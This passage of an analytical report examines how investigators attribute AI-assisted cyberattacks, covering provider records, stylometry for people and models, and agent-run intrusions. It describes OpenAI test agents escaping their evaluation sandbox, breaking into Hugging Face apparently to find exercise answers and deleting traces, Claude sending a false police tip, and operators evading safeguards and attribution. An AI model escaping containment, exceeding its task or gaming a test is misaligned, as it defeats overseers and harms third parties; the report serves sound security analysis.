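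People who email a company to blame their associates have a motive to lie, so Microsoft needed other evidence to check their claims. The allegations are also only Microsoft's side of a civil lawsuit. But the case shows that a provider doesn't have to identify everyone from its logs before it acts, because a lawsuit can produce evidence that the logs lack.

### Access keys in malware

A victim's evidence can also lead back to an account. Some malware uses a hosted model to write code during an attack, which normally requires an API key. If investigators find the key in the malware, they can give it to the provider, which can look up the account, its payment details and all its other activity. The key that JFrog found in the disguised password stealer offered investigators the same kind of lead.

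In September 2025, Google found malware called HONESTCUE that sends Gemini fixed prompts and receives code that downloads and runs another malicious program. The prompts look harmless on their own, so Gemini's safeguards might not flag them. But an analyst who has a copy of the malware knows what the prompts are for and can search the provider's records for the same wording.

Providers' records don't always identify who is responsible. Google Threat Intelligence Group had samples of the HONESTCUE malware and access to Gemini's records, but didn't connect the malware to any known group. It inferred that a single person or a small team was responsible, partly because one user had submitted the samples to VirusTotal, a site that checks files for malware.

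Providers' records can also expose false claims about where a model runs. Sellers on criminal forums advertised a hacking tool called Xanthorox as a private, self-hosted AI. Google found that the tool relied on several commercial models, including Gemini, and shut down the accounts behind it.

### When the records are misleading or incomplete

Stolen keys are perhaps the most serious problem, because they make an innocent customer look guilty. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. The activist's software switched between keys so that its requests would blend in with the real owners'. In another case, criminals used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A provider may still notice that several unrelated customers have started sending the same unusual prompts,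 but it can't assume that the account holders are responsible.

Resellers cause a similar problem because many people may share one account. Anthropic found an account, opened under a random email address, that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used it to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. If there were 13 customers and nothing distinguished them, a guess would have about an 8% chance of being right. The prompts may narrow the list, as they did here because the application described the laboratory.

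An AI company can itself be the intermediary. Anthropic found that some of the requests Moonshot forwarded to Claude came from a user it thought was probably connected with the Chinese army. The user wanted to know whether a person seen on surveillance cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. An analyst who looked only at the account would have blamed Moonshot for the surveillance.

Operators can also divide their work among several providers, so that no single provider sees all of it. A Chinese studio behind more than 20 fraudulent dating apps used Claude for its fake users' conversations, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model for pictures. The prompts given to Claude looked like ordinary role-play. In another case, a platform for biology researchers automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

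That platform also hid the content of its requests by using a service with zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store prompts and answers. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this, but it may leave investigators with nothing to search after an incident. Anthropic argues that providers need to retain some data to offer advanced biology capabilities safely. However, retention can also leave a provider holding personal information that people never chose to share with it. The conversations that Xiaomi allegedly sent to Claude contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people who had not chosen to give them to Anthropic.

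Finally, there may be no provider to keep records. Anthropic could detect GTG-1002 only because the attackers used a hosted model. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) predicts that the vast majority of AI-enabled attacks will be less visible than this one, and notes that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack used new AI capabilities. Investigators for the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models, but that much of this use is hard to track.

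### Do Chinese developers report misuse?

In *Dark models*, Kang Lee (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues that attacks using Chinese AI are harder to trace and stop because the companies that make it, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, don't report criminal use. Lee cites research by the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, which found that Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after they started using DeepSeek and other open-source models to scout targets and write malware.

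If hackers download DeepSeek's model and run it on their own machines, DeepSeek has no records to report. The same is true of American open-weight models. Lee's complaint about reporting applies only when hackers use a service that the Chinese company hosts.

Anthropic's September report gives Lee some support on hosted services. It describes engineers who used DeepSeek's service to build a case management system for Chinese police, and an IT worker who exposed live passwords for a Russian government database. The public learned about both from Anthropic, which saw the requests because DeepSeek had forwarded them. But DeepSeek may not regard work for the Chinese police as misuse. A Chinese company could also report crimes to the authorities without telling the public, so a lack of published reports doesn't show that it does nothing.

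Investigators can still trace an attack when the developer stays silent. TeamT5 connected the attacks to Chinese groups without DeepSeek's help, and Dream reconstructed the July attack on Taiwan without knowing which model the hackers had used. Some Chinese state-linked groups still use American models. Google Threat Intelligence Group caught one, APT31, using Gemini to plan tests of weaknesses in specific American targets. Lee is probably right that investigators are losing a useful source of evidence, but the main reason is that hackers can run models privately, whichever country the models come from.

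### Identity checks and shared records

Providers could make their records more useful by checking who their customers are. When Anthropic sees signs of resale or use from a country it doesn't serve, it can require users to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. It also has a programme that lets verified security professionals use Claude for work that could help either attackers or defenders. Checking only people who want access to riskier abilities intrudes on fewer people's privacy than checking every customer.

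Identity checks can lead to the wrong person. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who set up fake verification pages that passed victims' details to a real identity check. Each victim completed the check, and the criminal took over the verified session. Bans are also easy to get around. After Anthropic shut down the biology platform's accounts in May 2026, the operator was back within days and was using subscriptions under new identities within weeks.

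Sharing records would help most when an operator uses several providers. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend comparing activity across AI developers, cloud companies and services that resell access to many models. The House investigators also recommend sharing more information about threats. Anthropic already does some of this. For example, it gave other AI companies details of how the dating-app studio had used their models.

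Deciding what to share is difficult because prompts contain the most information about an operator's aims but also the private information of innocent customers and victims. Companies could start with narrower data, such as internet addresses and payment details linked to confirmed abuse, and share prompts only in response to formal legal requests. They would also need to record where each finding came from. Otherwise, if one provider wrongly connects an address with a hacking group and three others copy the label, an investigator could mistake a single error for agreement among four companies.

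## Identifying authors and models from style

Investigators can't use providers' records if they don't know which provider to ask, or if the operator ran a model privately. They may still have something the operator left behind, such as posts, prompts or a program. They can then use stylometry to try to identify the author from measurable habits of writing or coding. The author may be a person or an AI model, and success at identifying one is weak evidence of success at identifying the other.

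### How stylometry works

People use nearly interchangeable words, such as "since" and "because", in different proportions. Counting them in an anonymous text therefore gives a little information about its author, typically less than one bit according to *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012). One bit is enough to halve a list of suspects. Picking one person out of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, so an analyst needs many such clues. The usual procedure has four steps:

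1. Choose features that reflect habit more than subject matter. For prose, these might be the frequency of common words, the share of words in capitals and the grammatical structure of sentences.
2. Build a profile of each candidate by measuring these features in work they are known to have written.
3. Measure the same features in the anonymous text and rank the candidates by how well their profiles fit.
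4. Decide whether the best fit is good enough to name anyone. If it is weak, or hardly better than the second best, the analyst should abstain.

The last step matters most when the author may not be among the candidates. If two colleagues each claim to have written a program, the analyst has a closed set and only has to choose between them. Someone investigating malware usually has an open set, because the author may be someone nobody has considered. If the author isn't among the candidates, software that can't abstain will always name an innocent person.

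### Blogs and contest programs

In *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) tried to match posts to their authors by writing style across 100,000 blogs. They took three posts from a blog, treated them as anonymous and ranked all the blogs by similarity of style. The top guess was right 20% of the time, compared with 0.001% for a random guess. The right blog was among the top 20 in 35% of cases.

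Letting the software abstain raised its precision, the share of its answers that were right, from 20% to over 80%. But its recall, the share of all authors it correctly identified, fell to 10%.

Narayanan and colleagues also tested pairs of blogs by the same person, which could differ in subject and tone. The software found the second blog only about 12% of the time. Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016) found that matching works well within one kind of text but is difficult across blogs, tweets and Reddit comments. This seriously limits investigators, who may have only a suspect's emails to compare with an anonymous manifesto.

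Code gave much better results. Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015), in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, used nine short programs from each contestant in the Google Code Jam programming contest. They trained software on eight of the programs and tested whether it could identify the author of the ninth. It was right 98% of the time with 250 candidates and about 93% with 1,600. When all 250 had solved the same nine problems, so that the choice of problem could not reveal the author, it was right 95% of the time.

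Many of the most useful features concerned a program's structure, such as how deeply the programmer nested one instruction inside another. Accuracy barely changed when the researchers renamed the variables and removed comments and spaces. Among 20 programmers, heavier disguise reduced accuracy from 96% to 67%, but also made the programs nine times slower. Investigators often have only the compiled form of malware, which is harder to read. *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (Caliskan, 2015) reports accuracy of up to 96% with 100 candidates and 83% with 600, again on contest programs.

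Contest entries are much easier to attribute than most malware, which may combine code from several people. The true author was also always on the list of candidates in these experiments. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues separately tested what happens when the author is not on the list. Their software used 300 decision trees, each of which voted for one of 30 programmers, and it abstained if the winner got less than 15% of the votes. It correctly abstained on all 420 programs by 30 other people. However, the highest score was 14.7%, or 44 votes, so one more vote would have produced a false accusation. Even if the 420 programs counted as independent tests, the result would show only that the false positive rate is probably below about 0.7%.

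### Linking accounts by what people say

Language models have also made it practical to match accounts based mainly on what people write about. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with the same people's accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They first removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. A language model then summarised each account's posts as a short biography, and a search program found the 100 biographies most similar to each LinkedIn profile. Another model chose the most likely match or abstained, and a third checked the choice and gave a confidence score.

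The method searched about 89,000 accounts and correctly identified 45.1% of the people at 99% precision. That is about 445 correct matches and four or five wrong ones. An older method, which compared lists of attributes such as cities and employers, identified 0.1% at the same precision.

The people in this test had publicly linked their forum accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so they were probably less careful than someone who wants to stay hidden. The amount a person writes also matters. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users' comments in different film forums. At 90% precision, they identified 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten. Someone who opens an account for a single leak and posts nothing else leaves very little text to match.

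All 987 people also had an account among the candidates, which an investigator can't usually assume. To test the method without that assumption, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments into earlier and later profiles and added people who had no match. They estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, the method could find at least 9% of the matches at 90% precision.

This estimate is much less reliable than the main result. It depends on a false positive rate of about one in a million, but the test included only about 5,000 people without a match. Even if the method made no false matches among them, the true rate could be as high as 0.06%, in which case fewer than 2% of its matches would be right. An intelligence service that searched all of Reddit for an anonymous leaker could therefore get a high-confidence match to the wrong person.

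The method is cheap enough for many people to use or misuse. In a related experiment, having an AI agent search the web for the person behind an account cost one to four dollars. Governments could use the same technique to find dissidents or journalists' sources.

### Which model wrote a text

Models also have recognisable writing styles. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five models: ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the source of new answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Word choice explained much of this accuracy. For example, ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude more often used "according to". A classifier was still right 88.9% of the time when the researchers put the words in random order.

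Telling close relatives apart was harder. With four sizes of the same Qwen model, accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Some of these habits survive rewriting. Accuracy was 91.4% after another model had paraphrased the answers, 91.8% after translation into Chinese, and 58.1% after summarization. Sun and colleagues trained new classifiers on the rewritten texts to get these figures, so an investigator who didn't know that someone had rewritten a text, or how, would probably do worse.

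Errors can be bigger when the candidate list omits the true source. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, their classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. The results for the five models therefore don't show how well the method would work on text from an unknown model.

New versions of a model are also a problem. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on text from the oldest of four versions in each of five model families, then tested them on the three later versions. They compared Sun and colleagues' method with their own, ATLAS, which adapts a language model to each family's writing and calculates which adapted model makes the text most probable, while limiting the influence of any single word.

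| Texts in the test | Accuracy of the method from Sun and colleagues | Accuracy of ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar subjects and model versions | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| New subjects | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| New versions | 72.0% | 84.3% |
| New subjects and new versions | 65.3% | 74.3% |

The last row is probably the best guide to real cases, because companies release new versions frequently and investigators can't choose the subject. Even those figures apply only if the text came from one of the five families and nobody tried to disguise it.

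*Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that classifiers were 85.9% accurate on unaltered text, but deliberate rewriting made them attribute text to a chosen wrong model in 60.8% of cases. A stylistic match is therefore weak evidence whenever someone had a reason to frame a particular company.

A model can also acquire another model's style through training on its outputs, without any intent to deceive. When Sun and colleagues trained two different models on the same ChatGPT conversations, a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. ATLAS identified the teacher of every distilled model that Ko and colleagues tested. Like an inherited watermark, an inherited style could help show that a model was distilled, but it could also lead investigators to the wrong company.

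### Which model wrote a program

Published results for code range from very good to very poor. In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write web-server programs. Their classifier identified the right model 86.0% of the time, falling to 83.6% after a tool shortened the names in the code and 79.9% after the researchers scrambled the programs and partly restored them. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) reports 95.4% accuracy with C programs from five models.

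*AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) is a much harder test, with code in nine languages from 77 models in 11 families. It scores classifiers from 0 to 100, counting both missed and false attributions and giving each family equal weight. The best classifier scored 32.8 for naming the family. It recognised 81% of OpenAI's programs but only 7% of DeepSeek's, and mistook nearly half of StarCoder's for human work. On models that weren't in the training data, the classifiers scored 4.6 on average, which is no better than guessing.

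Orel and colleagues were testing their benchmark and didn't try to build the best possible classifier, so their scores may understate what is achievable. But Tihanyi and colleagues had unusually favourable conditions. All their programs were in JavaScript, all came from the same 250 tasks, and the true author was always one of the 20 models. An investigator with malware from an unknown model should expect results closer to those of Orel and colleagues.

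Code is hard to attribute to a model partly because the task determines much of a program's content. In *Code Fingerprints*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to remove this influence by comparing different models' solutions to the same problem and subtracting what they have in common. They suggest using the method to investigate security incidents, but their 91,804 programs solve short algorithmic puzzles and are very different from an attacker's tools.

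### The person behind the model

Even when investigators are certain which model produced a text or piece of code, they learn little about who used the model, because all its users get output in much the same style. Identifying the model is more useful for deciding which provider to ask for records.

AI also makes writing style weaker evidence of who wrote a text. *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* reported in 2012 that writers could avoid identification by changing their style by hand, but that nobody had fully automated this. Language models can now rewrite a text on request. The people promoting the International Burke Institute, for example, told ChatGPT to hide signs that they were Russian.

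Imitation is a worse problem than disguise because it can incriminate an innocent person. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warned in 2015 that a programmer could copy someone else's habits, although they thought an analyst would easily notice extra code added for that purpose. A complete rewrite by a model might be harder to notice. The rewriting experiments by Sun and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues used text written by models, so they don't show how much of a person's style would survive a rewrite.

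People who use AI still write prompts with their own spelling, phrasing and choice of language. Comments in a program may be in the operator's language too, and the choice of tasks can reveal interests or professional knowledge. Rewriting doesn't necessarily hide such things. In the Hacker News experiment, the matching software worked from model-written summaries that left out most of the original wording, but details of people's jobs and interests were enough to identify many of them.

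Investigators can use these clues only if they can get the prompts from a provider or from the operator's machine. The clues may also be less reliable than the published results suggest, because blogs and forum histories contain far more personal writing than a few instructions to a hacking agent. An operator can also copy prompts from someone else or write them in a foreign language.

### What a stylistic match can support

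An intelligence service can use a stylistic match as a lead, because it can look for other evidence before acting. But in the blog study, the top 20 candidates did not include the author in 65% of cases, so if an agency investigated only those 20 people, all of them would usually be innocent.

A court deciding whether one person is responsible needs to know how often an attribution method would wrongly link someone else's work to that person. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested this with software that classified disputed programs as written by a named suspect or by someone else. It correctly attributed all the suspect's programs, but it also attributed 18% of a stranger's programs to the suspect. A match is therefore only about 5.6 times as likely if the suspect wrote the program as if a stranger did. If other evidence had narrowed the possible authors to ten equally likely people, a match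 would raise the probability that the suspect wrote the program from 10% to about 38%. With 1,000 equally likely authors, the probability would rise from 0.1% to about 0.6%.

A stricter threshold would reduce false matches but miss more of the suspect's work. Before giving a match much weight, a court should ask for error rates from tests on the same kind of text or code, of similar length and with whatever rewriting the author may have used. It should also ask whether the tests included authors outside the candidate list. A classifier's accuracy on contest programs or unedited chatbot answers can't substitute for these tests.

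Investigators who found their suspect by searching for a matching style need separate evidence to confirm the identification, because they can't count the same match twice. *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* suggests, for example, that police could obtain login times for the top suspects from a blog host and compare them with the times of the anonymous posts.

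## Tracing attacks carried out by AI agents

When an AI agent carries out an attack, many of the habits investigators usually study are the agent's rather than a person's. The agent chooses the commands, writes much of the code and can work at any hour. Its operator still leaves some traces, such as the language of the instructions and the machines and accounts used to run the agent. In several cases from 2026, investigators learned in great detail what agents had done but far less about who had directed them.

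### exploit_agent: Russian comments and a staging server

On 16 November 2026, Google described a hacking system it calls exploit_agent. Google's analysts believe that Russian-speaking hackers used it for the first cyberattack run by AI with no human involved at any stage of the break-in. The system's agents compare widely used programs before and after a security update to infer which flaw the update fixed. They then write code to exploit the flaw and run it automatically.

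*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the attribution rests on Russian-language comments in the code. Google did not name a group or a state. One comment, in a configuration file, was an instruction to the user to enter API keys there and not in a chat. A model may have written it, since it reads like a chatbot's advice to its user. The comment would still be evidence of the operator's language, because models usually reply in the language of the request. But a forger who speaks no Russian could also have asked a model for Russian comments.

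The hackers' staging server, where they collected files, held victims' data that pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Investigators also found a program that removed rival hackers' backdoors from victims' machines. Criminals do this to keep a hacked machine to themselves, though spies might do it too.

These clues support Google's description of the hackers as Russian-speaking, but they don't justify blaming the Russian government. Any API keys entered in the configuration file would be a better lead. exploit_agent used leading models as well as locally hosted ones, so at least one provider may have records of part of the work.

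### The July attack on Taiwan

Dream, the Israeli firm that discovered the July 2026 attack on Taiwanese agencies, had much more evidence. According to the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT, the firm recovered an archive of 1,395 of the attackers' working files, which documented 12 waves of attacks. The files showed agents labelled A to Q, with up to eight running at once. One agent's job was to verify another's findings. Ynetnews' *Taiwan confirms AI-driven attack after Israeli firm investigation* (2026) reports that the targets included the justice ministry and the nuclear safety agency.

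Even with this archive, Dream could not determine which model the agents had used. Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* notes that the archived messages connected with the hacking tool were in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, while the stolen data was in Traditional Chinese, which Taiwan uses. This makes a Taiwanese attacker less likely, but people in Singapore and Malaysia also write Simplified Chinese, and a model can produce either script on request.

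OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* describes a "Chinese-language operator" and says that Dream did not attribute the attack to a specific actor or group. The published evidence does not identify the operator any further, but the phrase "China-linked" in both headlines may lead readers to think investigators had found a connection to the Chinese government.

Taiwan's digital ministry said there were "clear indications" that the attacks came from overseas, but it published little evidence for this. According to ChinaTechNews, the ministry also called the operation a hybrid of conventional hacking and AI agents, which casts some doubt on descriptions of the attack as fully autonomous. Human involvement helps investigators because people can make the kinds of mistakes that exposed earlier hackers.

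Victims' locations are weak evidence of an attacker's location. The lone operator of BOSSAI, the network of 12 agents that Acronis exposed in November, was in Taiwan but attacked targets there too, including emergency services.

### GREYVIBE: people who use AI throughout

The group that the Finnish security firm WithSecure calls GREYVIBE has targeted Ukraine since at least August 2025. Its members have sent deceptive emails and set up fake websites. One of the sites, for a Ukrainian adult club, infected soldiers' devices. The group used ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Ideogram to make lures, write malware and produce commands to run on victims' machines. People still directed the work, so investigators could study their habits as well as patterns in the models' output.

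WithSecure found Russian comments in many parts of the group's code and Russian-language control panels for its malware. The operators' and developers' machines used Russian settings and Moscow time, and the group's server clocks were also set to Moscow time. The operators' activity followed Moscow working hours for several months. Someone could fake any of this, but keeping false working hours for months takes far more effort than adding a comment to a program.

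The evidence about who the group works for is less clear. WithSecure gives a separate judgement on each claim:

| Claim about GREYVIBE | WithSecure's judgement |
|---|---|
| Its activities align with Russian state interests | High confidence |
| It has ties to the wider world of cybercrime | Moderate confidence |
| Its members include current or former cybercriminals | Low to moderate confidence |
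| It continues UAC-0098, an earlier group that probably included former criminals | Low likelihood |
| Its exact relationship with the Russian state | Unclear |

The only high-confidence claim concerns which targets GREYVIBE chose and what it did to them. On its own, that would put the group in the "state-aligned" category of the EEAS matrix. But some evidence points to ordinary criminals. The group installed cryptocurrency-mining software on a few victims' machines, and its developers gave early files names such as "totallyunsus" and "cuteuwu". WithSecure suggests that Russian intelligence may have absorbed such people, given them tasks or combined them with its own staff, but it doesn't choose between these explanations.

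WithSecure first thought that only GREYVIBE used PhantomRelay, a program for controlling victims' computers, but later found the same malware in seemingly unrelated criminal operations. An analyst who had treated PhantomRelay as proof of GREYVIBE's involvement would have blamed the group for those operations too.

### What the public record can show

*AI Hacking Incidents*, a website that collects published reports of attacks in which hackers used AI, listed 289 incidents between January 2023 and 17 November 2026. There were 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026. In 197 of the 289 incidents AI only assisted a human. It worked semi-autonomously in 67 and ran on its own in 25. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) gives each case one of three grades:

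| Grade | Incidents | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 146 | The model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator says the attackers used AI and has evidence such as account records or recovered prompts |
| Strong | 110 | A credible security firm or agency infers the use of AI from traces such as code that a model seems to have written |
| Suspected | 33 | The use of AI is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's own claim |

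The grades measure only the evidence that attackers used AI. An incident such as GTG-1002 can therefore count as confirmed because the provider saw its model being used in the attack, even if outsiders can't check the provider's claim about who the attackers were.

The reports name a model in only 119 of the 289 incidents (41%). Providers can recognise use of their own models and often publish what they find, so attacks with privately run models are probably more common among the other 170. Confirmation is also rare, since only 57 incidents, about a fifth, have reports from two or more independent publishers. According to the website, its figures are based on published reports, so the rise in 2026 could partly reflect more interest in the subject.

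### Do shared agents hide their operators?

AI could make it much harder to group attacks by shared tools and habits. WithSecure warns that a group able to keep rewriting its malware with AI may leave too few stable features to track. WithSecure researcher Mohammad Kazem Hassan Nejad says AI gives GREYVIBE a "largely fresh operational profile".

Groups that don't write their own tools may all use the same ones. Otto reports that hackers used the open-source frameworks CAIRN and PentAGI in activity against an American aerospace organisation and targets across Asia. Suppose a third of hacking groups always used a certain framework and the rest never did. Finding it in two attacks would be only three times as likely if one group carried out both as if two unrelated groups did. For a custom tool that only one group in 1,000 used, it would be 1,000 times as likely.

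Agents may leave more evidence than human hackers do. Google's researchers found that tools like exploit_agent sacrifice stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces. Agents also write plans, notes and reports for one another, which is why Dream's archive was informative. Acronis found that BOSSAI's agents sometimes produced more information than their operator could handle.

Investigators can use such records instead of habits to link attacks. The security firm Trend Micro was tracking a group it calls SHADOW-AETHER-040. Leaked conversations between the group and its AI agent described break-ins at six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. The details matched a news story about an unnamed group of hackers, and technical data from a later report confirmed that the two groups were the same. This is a much better link than a similar coding style would be,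 though it doesn't identify any of the hackers.

AI's mistakes can also help investigators. WithSecure thinks GREYVIBE probably used AI to develop LegionRelay, another of the group's programs. Design flaws in LegionRelay exposed part of the server behind it, and WithSecure used them to watch the group's activity for months.

In the published cases, the extra traces that agents leave seem to have helped investigators more than the loss of operators' distinctive habits has hurt them. But these cases, like other published hacks, mostly involve operators who made mistakes. If an operator ran a common framework on a private machine and deleted the logs, researchers would have no distinctive habits or revealing archive to study. Agents therefore make attribution depend more on whether investigators can obtain the operator's machine or a provider's records.

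### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack with safeguards turned down. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the exercises. About 700 agents took part, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). The article summarises a six-day inquiry at OpenAI by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations.

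Hugging Face knew none of this when it shut the intruder out on 13 July. While doing so, it retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had used as a base. By comparing those logs with its own, the company reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* gives the exact total as 17,613.

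The analysis itself required AI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) explains that the company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would normally take days.

Few victims obtain such a complete record of an attack, yet Hugging Face could not tell which model was behind it, or even whether the attacker had bypassed the safeguards of a hosted model or used an unrestricted open-weight one. A command looks the same whichever model wrote it. The agents also worked through an outside machine, so tracing the connections led to that machine and not to OpenAI.

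OpenAI didn't know either. The table follows the dates in OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in July | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Announces an attack by agents running an unknown model | |
| 17 | | Asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 | | Notices suspicious activity in an ExploitGym test but sees no connection with the attack |
| 20 | Says it has already replaced two of the stolen credentials and recognises two other clues | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and asks for their replacement |
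| 21 | | Publicly discloses its role |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's first contact to 16 July, based on a talk the company gave in August. The difference in dates doesn't affect how the two companies made the connection.

OpenAI and Hugging Face found three matches between their findings on 20 July. OpenAI had discovered that its agents were storing files in somebody's account at another company, which OpenAI's report calls Organization 1. Hugging Face had come across the same account. The files included Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced because its intruder had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the hostname (network name) of an internal OpenAI server.

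Credentials are normally long random strings, so two investigations would hardly ever find the same ones by coincidence. But users had accidentally exposed some of the credentials the agents collected, so an unrelated hacker could have found those too. The credentials and the storage account also weren't independent clues, since OpenAI found one inside the other. The hostname made a coincidence much harder to believe.

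Together, the three matches were very strong evidence that both companies were investigating the same incident, but they didn't show that OpenAI's agents were the attackers. An outsider who had hacked both companies could have left the same clues, making OpenAI another victim, like Karen in Lin's example. The matches would be about equally likely under either explanation, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. OpenAI's own records settled the question because they connected the activity to a test the company had started.

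The companies made this connection partly by luck. Willison points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible only because it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. A hostile operator would not have made that request. Without it, Hugging Face could still have followed up a storage account and a hostname and asked OpenAI about the server, but it would have depended on OpenAI to check its records and answer honestly.

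Those records also showed things that the victim couldn't see. OpenAI found that many agents had taken part and that they ran on two models, whereas Hugging Face's account of the attack refers only to "the agent". An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. On 19 July a third model, also unreleased, found access keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them inside OpenAI's own network. Two intrusions with the same stolen key may therefore involve different models.

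### Wrong names and misleading behaviour

On 30 July Hugging Face corrected its account of the outside machine. The machine ran a test harness, a program that gives agents hacking exercises and checks their answers. It carried the name of CyberGym, a public set of exercises similar to ExploitGym, so readers could easily have assumed that the researchers behind one of these projects were involved.

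Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that, according to the correction, ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part in OpenAI's test. An unknown third party had set up the harness, labelled it CyberGym, and added an access point that the original CyberGym software doesn't have. Modal, the cloud company that hosted the machine, said that nobody had compromised its platform; the agents had broken into one customer's program.

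The mistake is easy to make because anyone can download open-source software, change it and run it under its original name. The label on a machine shows what software its owner says is running, but doesn't identify the owner. Modal would know which customer rented the machine, but that customer's only part in the attack may have been leaving a program open to the internet.

Investigators who assumed that a human was in charge could also have mistaken the agents' caution for the discipline of an experienced spy. Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira noticed that whenever an agent gave the cloud service a destructive command, it used a setting that only simulates the result. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

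BOSSAI shows the same problem with the choice of targets. Its operator had told the agents not to ask questions, and they skipped a Honduran military base because they decided it was outside their task. An analyst could have inferred that the attacker wanted to avoid provoking an army, but the operator may not have known about the base.

The data the Hugging Face intruder accessed gave a clue to its purpose. The only customer content it accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym exercises and solutions. These would have been of little use to a spy or a thief, but valuable to an agent being tested on those exercises. This points to someone who was running such a test, which would have left fairly few suspects.

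Four days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and the discovery of OpenAI's role. Schneier thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. A wrong guess about the model's origin during those four days could have been nearly as harmful. Hugging Face avoided that risk by saying it didn't know which model the attacker had used.

### What outsiders found in September

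The agents had also left evidence on public websites. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September by Alex Forman, Mishka Kharlov and others, describes how outsiders found it. Earlier that month, Forman, Kharlov and a colleague learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their start-up's product in June. The three searched for other traces and found links on a public link-shortening site that each contained a piece of a program and the address of the next piece.

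The team scanned millions of links and reassembled more than 80,000 programs and other messages. One program scanned Hugging Face's internal network. Another chain of links mentioned the internal OpenAI server whose hostname had helped connect the two investigations. Hugging Face hadn't known about this list of links, but confirmed that the contents duplicated material it had already found itself.

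The links had been public for more than two months, so outsiders could in principle have used them in July to connect the attack with OpenAI, without help from either company. But they would have had to know where to look, and the team started looking only after OpenAI had admitted its role. The discovery supports the view that agents leave a lot of evidence. The team also found attempts to delete traces of the attack, which shows that agents may try to remove that evidence.

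### The false police tip

Hugging Face had good reasons to investigate, but many agents do things that nobody has a reason to trace. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed in October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and this was one of them.

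A false tip that Anthropic's Claude sent to the police ended up marked as spam. It would have looked to them like another unreliable message. Even if they had wanted to find the sender, an internet address would at best have led them to a company's network. Only Anthropic's records could easily show that Claude had sent the tip, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. The police called that delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

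Forman and his colleagues had likewise found out about OpenAI's agents only months later. In both cases, the company that ran the agents had the best evidence, and the people affected didn't know they had a reason to ask for it.

### Identifiers for agents

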